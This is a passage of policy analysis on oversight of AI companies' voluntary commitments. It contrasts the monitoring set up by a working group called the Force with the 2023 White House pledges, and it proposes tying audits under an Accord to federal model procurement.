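Monitoring is better than it was in 2023, when the White House collected promises but set no schedule for checking them. The Force has a working group, a list of dates and the prospect of further meetings, so a company that misses a deadline can expect questions. But the Force has no budget for technical staff and may dissolve after its report. If it hands its functions to an agency, as the charter allows, the choice of agency will matter more than most of the report's contents.

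The Accord fails the last part of the test because an AI company that dismisses its auditor loses nothing automatically. When a telephone company broke its commitments to Team Telecom, the FCC could revoke its licence. The administration could change this for some AI companies without waiting for Congress, by making a satisfactory audit a condition of selling models to federal agencies. The largest companies could still refuse, but the officials who met the six signatories in December would have federal contracts to withhold.
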